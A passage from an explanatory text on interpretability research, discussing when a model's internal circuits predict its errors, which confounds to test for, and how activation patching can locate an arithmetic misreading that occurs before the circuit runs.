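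A circuit can also predict errors just because it closely copies the model. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), further training concentrates a behaviour in fewer connections. The gap between answer scores in the resulting circuit predicted the original model's errors with a median AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for a circuit of the same size taken from the model before this training. The original model's own gap would have an AUROC of 1.00, since it determines which answers count as errors. A circuit's prediction is therefore more informative if it adds information that the model's output doesn't already give, as the loading did in the arithmetic study.

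| Possible cause of a good prediction | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| The measure tracks difficulty | Compare right and wrong answers to the same problem, or to equally hard ones |
| Any activity at that place would do | Use random directions, or a circuit for an unrelated task |
| The measure repeats the model's confidence | Check whether it improves a prediction that already uses entropy |
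| The measure is a side effect of success | Disable or swap the activity and see whether the answer changes as expected |

### When a correct explanation predicts poorly

Huang and colleagues found that alignments with a higher IIA were generally better at predicting whether the model would answer correctly, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some variables in early layers had a high IIA but predicted this poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

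The verdicts on code show the same problem. In some layers of gpt-oss, swaps changed the verdict as intended 91% to 95% of the time, but value probing in those layers had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58 on new languages. The directions control the verdict, but the model can represent a wrong verdict as clearly as a right one, so finding where it stores the verdict doesn't necessarily help us tell whether the verdict is correct.

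In arithmetic, a prediction may fail because another part of the model makes an error before or after the circuit runs. Suppose a model is asked in Italian to add 44 and 22, and it misreads "quarantaquattro" (44) as 40. The numeric circuit could then correctly add 40 and 22 to produce 62. This failed prediction counts against the claim that the circuit is enough for a right answer, but not against the claim that the circuit does the addition.

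Researchers can locate the fault by giving the model the same problem in digits and copying activity from that run into the Italian one. If replacing the activity for the misread number corrects the answer, the fault lies before the circuit. If the answer stays wrong after they replace the circuit's own activity with activity from a successful run, the fault is probably in a later step or on a path outside the circuit.

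They can also make the prediction more specific. An explanation that includes the misreading predicts the answer 62, not just a wrong answer. Because so many wrong answers are possible, correctly predicting the exact wrong answer on several prompts would be much better evidence than correctly predicting only that the model will fail on them.
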